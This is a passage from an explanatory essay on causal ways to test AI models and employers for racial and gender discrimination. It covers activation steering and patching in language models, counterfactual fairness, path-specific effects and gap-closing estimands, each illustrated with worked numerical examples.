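|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Perceived competence can therefore affect hiring, but it transmits discrimination only if race or gender also affects perceived competence, and the evidence for that is weaker. Fuentes and Mueller report that demographic details shifted the models' expertise scores for people asking professional questions, but that the differences by gender and race were not significant. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups either. In Llama, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the model may not normally rely on this direction in hiring. The results for social class are stronger, since models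 wrote at a different reading level for users who said they had a high or low income.

### What else a direction carries

A direction learned from names can encode anything that names convey. Nguyen and Tan's search favors subspaces that reproduce the effect of a name, whether that effect comes from race, gender or social class. The exclusion problem therefore also arises inside the model. Using hundreds of names does not solve it if the Black names as a group suggest a lower social class.

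Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined what such directions contain. They trained classifiers to recognize race from activations, found individual units ("neurons") whose output pointed in the directions the classifiers had learned, and listed the words each unit made more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, a unit associated with Black people promoted "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", while one associated with Asian people promoted Chinese surnames. In all three models studied, units associated with Native Americans promoted words about colonialism.

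Medical notes that stated a patient's race also led to partly different units than notes that only mentioned a language or country. A model may have several overlapping representations of race, which would help explain why Nguyen and Tan's subspace did poorly when the prompt stated race outright.

As with an employer's beliefs about class, these associations violate exclusion only if they do not result from perceived race. A direction found by averaging looks the same whether or not they result from it.

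An effect of writing style can easily look like an effect of gender. Van Koevering and Field (*It's How You Ask*, 2026) took 427 real requests for help with e-mails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "we", or in men's. Four models tended to respond to the women's style with simpler text, and GPT-4's responses were also less formal. Asking GPT-4 to sign off with a woman's or man's name made no difference.

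A simple classifier using Llama 3.2 3B's internal activations identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, with both figures peaking at layer 5. Patching activations from the men's version into the women's version changed the model's predictions most in the first eight layers. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, but the patch copied the wording along with anything the model had inferred from it. Since the classifier could partly identify the gender of the name, yet that gender had no effect, it is at least as plausible that the model responded directly to the wording.

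### States that never occur naturally

Changing a model's internal representation requires an assumption similar to believability, the assumption that an altered application still looks real. The altered activations must resemble those the model normally produces, because later layers learned to handle only the activations they usually receive from earlier ones. If a researcher creates an activation unlike any of these, the result may be weak evidence of how the model usually decides.

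In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search and adding an average difference, and found that all three produced activations outside the model's natural range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they also built a small network in which it is harmful.

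The network accepts applicants whose activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) and rejects those whose activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean accepted activation minus the mean rejected activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One of the network's units adds the first two numbers of an activation, subtracts the last two, and becomes active only if the result is above zero.

| Applicant | Activation | Result for this unit |
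|---|---|---|
| Accepted | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Accepted | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Rejected | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Rejected | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |
| First rejected applicant after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

Even at a strength of 1, adding the average difference gets this applicant accepted only by activating a unit that is inactive for every real applicant. Someone who saw only the decision would think they had found the normal reason for acceptance.

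The mortgage experiment multiplied the average difference in activations between names by up to 40. Tripathy and Buckmann report that this difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so the largest change was roughly 40% of that size. At its natural size, the difference changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that someone who can alter the model's activations could make it deny mortgages, but weak evidence that race influences its ordinary decisions.

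Other experiments had similar problems. When Nguyen and Tan deleted Gemma's race subspace in a hiring task, the model rejected every applicant. It did the same when they deleted a random subspace of equal size. Because it rejected everyone, its bias score was 0, the best possible score. Hu and colleagues changed the units they had identified in Qwen 2.5 7B while it guessed patients' race from notes. A moderate change corrected all the errors they targeted, but a change four times as strong made the model answer "Unknown" 63% of the time.

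Researchers can check for this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which is not about demographics, found that its altered activations stayed within the natural variation between prompts. As a control, it also patched the next token. This caused about as large a disturbance but restored none of the model's original confidence, whereas patching the token of interest restored 24%. A similar control for race would show whether a decision changed because of what the patch contained or only because patching disturbed the model.

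### Information that is present but unused

A model's activations can encode race without that encoding affecting anything the model does. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied this in Mistral 7B, using 169 groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and religion. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much real members' answers to American opinion surveys differed and how much the model's activations for the two groups differed. The correlation between these differences was as high as 0.63 for some types of group, after correcting for picking the best of more than a thousand places in the model. The activations therefore represented fairly accurately which groups disagree with one another.

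The model barely used the map. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed its predicted survey answers by about 0.004, compared with an average prediction error of 0.37. This insensitivity to identity is a failure in a model meant to imitate survey respondents, but it would be desirable in a hiring model.

The map was clearest in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One head matched the surveys significantly for all six types of group, but patching it alone never moved the answers significantly in the right direction. For groups defined by race and religion, it did worse than patching random heads in all 12 pairs tested. Patching all 32 heads in the same layer had only one effect that was significant after correction for multiple tests, for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the map was among the least accurate. Stronger patches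 made the results worse.

Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly guessed that 395 of 537 white patients were Asian, mostly from mentions of a language or country. The units linked to such indirect cues for Asian patients were more active than those linked to explicit racial terms, but changing the units linked to explicit terms corrected more errors.

Datta and colleagues' two conditions are still useful here because they separate association from influence. Their measure of influence also has an advantage over strong steering because it substitutes a value that the same step produced for another real person. The value is therefore always natural, although its combination with the other values may not be.

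### Which assumptions remain

Researchers who change activations directly do not need a signal that the decision-maker will notice, but they still have to show that they changed perceived race (the first stage). Ahsan and colleagues tested this by asking the model to name the patient's race. This is a reasonable check, but a patch could change the race the model names without changing whatever affects its medical judgment.

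Confounding is also easier to avoid, since researchers decide which activations to alter, but the texts used to find a direction can reintroduce it. For example, a researcher might compare a model's average activations on real medical notes about Black and white patients. If the notes about Black patients mention poor neighbourhoods more often, the difference will partly reflect poverty. Applications that are identical except for the name avoid this problem, because they differ only in what the name conveys.

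Coverage, the assumption that the change captures the whole path in question, becomes harder to establish. A model may store the same information at several tokens and layers, so altering one copy can leave the decision unchanged even if race affects it. Robbani altered one layer at a time and acknowledges that this could explain some of the null results.

Researchers must still justify what they hold fixed. A prosecutor might read two previous arrests differently depending on the defendant's race. If a model does the same, its early layers might encode race and the number of arrests, and its middle layers might combine them into an estimate of how many offences the defendant has committed. Swapping the representation of race in an early layer lets that estimate change, while swapping it after the estimate has formed holds the estimate fixed and measures only the effect of race that doesn't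 pass through it. Choosing a layer therefore partly means deciding whether the model should be allowed to interpret the same record differently for Black and white defendants.

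## What can be asked when no proxy will serve?

Changing a name on an application, or an activation inside a model, can't reveal harm that happened before the application. Suppose schools with mostly Black pupils rarely offer advanced mathematics, and an engineering firm hires only people who took it. Changing a signal of race would not alter the firm's decisions, yet Black applicants lose jobs because of the schools they went to.

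Researchers can study such harms by setting race in a causal model anyway, or by imagining a change to something later in life, such as access to the course. They can also compare how much the course helps each group, or ask what else would have had to be different for a Black applicant to get the job.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to a person if it would have treated them the same way had they belonged to another group:

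P(R_{A←a}(U) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R_{A←a′}(U) = r | X = x, A = a)

for every decision r and every other group a′. U stands for the person's background, meaning everything about them that the variables in the graph do not cause. Setting race in this way also changes schooling, income and whatever else race affects.

Suppose that Black applicants average 40 on a mathematics test and white applicants average 60, entirely because of their schools. The model says that each person's score is their group's average plus U. A Black applicant scored 50, and the firm requires 60. The calculation has three steps:

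1. **Abduction:** work out her background from the evidence. She scored 10 points above her group's average, so U = 10.
2. **Action:** set her race to white.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate her score, which becomes 60 + 10 = 70.

The firm would have hired her if she had been white, so its rule is unfair to her. A rule that accepts anyone at least 5 points above their group's average would be fair because it depends only on U, though applying it requires knowing each applicant's race.

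The calculation assumes that she would have been 10 points above average in the other group too. But perhaps quiet pupils do better in one kind of school and talkative pupils in the other, so that anyone above average in one group would have been equally far below average in the other. If scores are spread symmetrically around each average, this model predicts the same distribution of scores within each group as the first. Under this model, she would have scored 50 as a white applicant, and the firm would still have rejected her.

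As with other counterfactuals about individuals, even a randomized experiment could not show which model is right. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable" and treat their models as provisional.

A designer can avoid the problem by using only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* applies this idea to a married man whose chance of a loan is 60%. To estimate how he would have fared if divorced, it leaves out his income and work experience, which marital status may affect, and finds that his chance would still be 60%. But this loses whatever income and experience reveal about him, and there may be few variables that race or gender doesn't affect.

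Kusner and colleagues faced that difficulty when predicting first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex influenced all the available academic measures. One of their models therefore inferred a hidden trait, "knowledge", and another used the part of each student's earlier results that race and sex did not predict. The first model's typical prediction error was about 6% larger than that of a model that used everything, including race and sex, and the second's was about 5% larger. The researchers tested fairness by assuming that their causal model was true, so the test could not have revealed a mistake in it.

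Another question is what it means to set someone's race. Kusner and colleagues treat setting race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that we must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours.

### Is it the same as equal success rates?

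Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They show that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change can make any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence.

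The test scores show one way the two can differ. The rule that accepts people at least 5 points above their group's average accepts the same share of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity under both models. But under the second model, it would accept our applicant as a Black woman and reject her as a white one.

A predictor can also be counterfactually fair without demographic parity if it uses something that is correlated with race but not caused by it. For example, a causal graph might show race and family wealth as separate results of the same history. A rule based on wealth would then count as counterfactually fair while accepting far more white applicants. Rosenblatt and Witter's first result therefore needs the assumption that any correlation between race and a predictor's inputs comes from race's effect on those inputs.

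Recent research tries to rely less on a single model. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) covers cases where the causal graph is uncertain, and measures unfairness by counting the decisions that switch when the attribute changes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) looks for the range of answers compatible with the data when the data do not determine just one.

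*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares decisions about people similar to a complainant with decisions about people similar to the person she would have been in the other group. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman and would also have rejected her as a man, so it is counterfactually fair to her. Her complaint still looks reasonable if the model rejects eight of ten women like her but only three of ten men like the man she would have been.

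### Fair and unfair paths

Under counterfactual fairness, every effect of gender is unfair, including effects that most people would accept. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, instead define discrimination as an effect along particular paths in the causal graph. Someone must choose these paths for each case. For example, they think a fitness test may be fair for selecting construction workers but not accountants.

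In their example, a construction agency considers applicants' strength and how many children they have, both of which are related to gender. Most people would accept the influence of strength but not that of children. To add some numbers, suppose the agency hires everyone who passes a strength test and has no young children:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 60% | 40% |
| Have young children | 10% | 30% |
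| Get the job | 54% | 28% |

Assume that having children is unrelated to passing the test. If C is whether a person has young children and W is their test result, the effect along the unfair path is

E[R(C(man), W(woman))] − E[R(C(woman), W(woman))].

In the first term, women keep their current test results but have the children they would have had as men, so 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% would get the job. The second term is the 28% who actually get it. On this view, eight points of the 26-point gap are therefore discrimination, and the other 18 come from the test.

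The calculation still assumes that we can set gender separately along different paths, though it doesn't require knowing each woman's counterfactual life exactly. An unrecorded trait that affects both a mediator and the decision can make the effect impossible to calculate, even from unlimited data. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing trait, calculating bounds, or estimating a larger effect that includes the unfair path. The larger effect works as a limit on discrimination only if the additional paths push in the same direction. They reject deleting inconvenient arrows from the graph, which they call "redefining success".

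One study tested a method for limiting unfair effects of race on predictions of reoffending. It used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The study treated the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect as unfair. In a model without the limit, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct effect alone. Keeping this figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%. Unequal policing would be a reason to treat the effect through convictions as unfair too.

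### Changing something that comes later

We can ask how much of a racial gap would remain if people had more equal schooling, which doesn't require imagining that anyone's race were different. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend this way of interpreting regressions that include race. They note that the interpretation depends on whether the analyst adjusts for social and economic position early or late in life. Equalizing childhood circumstances would also change much of what follows from them, while equalizing adult incomes would leave childhood differences unchanged. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) therefore separately defines the gap that would remain after equalizing a childhood variable, a later one, or both.

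Lundberg (2024), in *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, applies the idea to any treatment that someone could change. Let T be whether a pupil takes advanced mathematics and Y whether they later get a technical job. If Black pupils took the course at the rate white pupils do, the remaining gap would be

Σₜ P(T = t | white) × (E[Y | T = t, white] − E[Y | T = t, Black]).

Suppose 60% of white pupils and 20% of Black pupils take the course. White pupils have a 50% chance of a technical job with the course and 20% without it. Black pupils have a 30% chance with the course and 15% without it. Assume that, within each group, who takes the course is random.

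| | White pupils who get a technical job | Black pupils who get a technical job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 38% | 18% | 20 points |
| Black pupils take the course at the white rate | 38% | 24% | 14 points |
| Everyone takes the course | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Nobody takes the course | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Equal access to the course closes 6 points of the 20-point gap. Giving everyone the course helps both groups but leaves the gap unchanged, because white pupils gain more from it. Abolishing the course shrinks the gap most, but it does so by making everyone who would have taken it worse off, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

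*Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) breaks down a gap by changing who gets the treatment in steps. First, a lottery within each group decides who takes the course, which makes no difference here because chance already decides. Next, Black pupils take it at the white rate, which removes 6 points. Then nobody takes it, which removes another 9 points that were due to the course helping white pupils more and leaves 5 points that the course cannot explain.

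These calculations fail if more able or ambitious pupils choose the course and the data don't record those traits, because the estimated effect of the course then includes some of the effect of the traits. Researchers can check how much unrecorded traits might change the estimate, as *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) does for the share of a gap in suicidal thoughts that equal parental support might remove.

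The effect of an intervention also depends on how many people receive it. If everyone took advanced mathematics, employers might stop treating it as a sign of talent, which would change the effect of taking it. Lundberg suggests asking what gap we would see in a small sample of people who received the treatment while everyone else carried on as before. This gap is easier to estimate, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a government gave the treatment to everyone.

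Lundberg applied the method to class origins and pay, using American surveys from 1975 to 2018. People whose fathers had professional jobs earned roughly 38% more than those whose fathers had working-class jobs, and were more likely to have professional jobs themselves (24% compared with 8%). Lundberg estimates that if a sample of people were assigned to professional jobs, those whose fathers had such jobs would still earn about 31% more, because both groups would gain by similar amounts.

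Lundberg acknowledges that the data probably leave out traits that affect both occupation and pay. People from working-class families face higher barriers to professional jobs, so those who get them may be unusually capable. If so, the calculation exaggerates how much these jobs would help other people from such families, and the remaining gap would be larger than calculated.

### Comparing effects between groups

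Holland, who denied that race is a cause, advised researchers to study its statistical interaction with things that are causes, meaning how the effect of a treatment differs between racial groups. In the example, this difference is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | white] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Black] = 30 − 15 = 15 points,

where Y(1) is the outcome with the course and Y(0) the outcome without it. Researchers could estimate it with an ordinary experiment that gives places on the course by lottery. They would only need to know each pupil's race, not imagine changing it.

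*Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (2022) points out that this difference equals the change the treatment makes to the gap. The gap in the table is 5 points if nobody takes the course and 20 if everyone does, a difference of 15. Holland's question and Lundberg's are therefore closely connected.

Whether an effect differs between groups can depend on how we measure it. If a course raised one group's chances of a job from 10% to 20% and another's from 20% to 40%, the second group would gain twice as many percentage points, but both groups' chances would double. Researchers need to say which comparison matters and why.

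How they report interactions also matters. In a standard regression, one group is the reference, and the main effect is the effect in that group. With white pupils as the reference, the main effect of the mathematics course would be 30 points, although the effect is only 15 for Black pupils. In *Regression with race-modifiers*, Kowal (2024) proposes constraints that avoid making one race the reference. Kowal applied them to the reading scores of 27,638 pupils in North Carolina and found that the estimated effects of residential segregation, fine-particle air pollution and mothers' age at birth differed by race. Nobody randomized these factors, so some of the differences may come from other things that vary with them.

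A difference in effects can be a clue to discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that stronger résumés helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. In the mathematics example, the same 15-point difference could arise either because employers value the course less when a Black applicant has taken it or because Black pupils had worse teachers.

### Keeping race and changing the starting conditions

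A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the causal relations as they are and changes the starting conditions that led to the outcome. For example, if a barometer that was working normally had shown a lower reading, the air pressure would have had to be lower. If someone had instead moved the needle by hand, the weather would have been the same. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) developed a formal version of backtracking.

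*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals to study discrimination without changing anyone's race. In its main example, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group but only to members of the minority whose qualifications exceed a threshold. Suppose qualifications average 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. A minority applicant with a score of −1 would have needed at least one more point to get the offer that a majority applicant with the same score receives.

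To compare groups, researchers first choose an opportunity set S, the changeable characteristics that they think represent a person's opportunities. Groups have equal counterfactual opportunity if

P(S* | R* = r, A = a) = P(S* | R* = r, A = a′) for every outcome r,

where the asterisks mark values in the imagined situation. In the example, minority applicants with offers would have an average score of 0.8, while majority applicants with offers would average 0. The employer therefore demands more of the minority.

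The method still needs a causal model and a judgment about what people can change and how far. But it never replaces an equation, so it does not need to assume modularity. This greatly weakens Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that we cannot change one part of a social category and leave the rest intact.

In its simplest form, though, the comparison may involve little counterfactual reasoning. If each changeable characteristic could take any value with the frequency that value has in the population, the group-level answer is the distribution of qualifications among people who actually receive each outcome. We could find the averages of 0.8 and 0 by looking at the people who got offers.

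This also explains why, in simulations by Bynum and colleagues, even a predictor that decides at random fails their test when qualifications differ between groups. Suppose a firm hires by lottery from the pupils in the earlier example. Among those it hires, 60% of the white people and 20% of the Black people will have taken advanced mathematics, so the groups do not have equal opportunity by this definition. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness would require changing whatever made the qualifications unequal. Someone who considers the inequality acceptable can instead leave the course out of the opportunity set.

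The same pattern appeared in the law-school data. When the admission test score counted as part of a student's opportunities, every predictor tried failed the fairness test, including a random one and one built to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Failing the fairness test can therefore draw attention to unequal schooling, but it does not show that the decision-maker treated anyone unfairly.

### The two employers again

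We can compare these approaches by applying them to the two employers described at the start. Both require a degree that 60% of men and 30% of women have, but only the second penalizes women's names.

| Question | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher would women's interview rate be if they had been men? | 30 points | 37 points |
| How much of that effect does not run through degrees? | None | 16 points |
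| What gap would remain if women had men's rate of degrees? | None | 16 points |
| How much more does a degree help men than women? | No difference | 27 points |
| What share of rejected men and women have a degree? | None of either | 5% of men, 11% of women |
| How much does changing every name from a woman's to a man's raise the interview rate? | Not at all | 15 points |

Both employers fail counterfactual fairness, because gender affects who gets a degree. The next two questions have the same answers because they use the same arithmetic, but the first requires us to imagine changing gender, while the second requires only a change in education. Among rejected applicants, Bynum and colleagues' test compares the share who have degrees. Among people who get interviews, it finds no difference at either employer, because they all have degrees.

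Answering any question except the last requires records of whatever else affects interviews. Suppose a third employer never looks at names but rejects graduates with poor grades, and women with degrees happen to have poor grades more often. If the records omit grades, this employer could look exactly like the second one. An experimenter who put different names on the same applications would find no effect at this employer, and so could tell it apart from the second.

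*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a similar test for hiring models, which neutralizes proxies in an application and checks whether the decision changes. The first employer would pass such a test, so we would have to study the schools to find out whether discrimination caused the difference in degrees.
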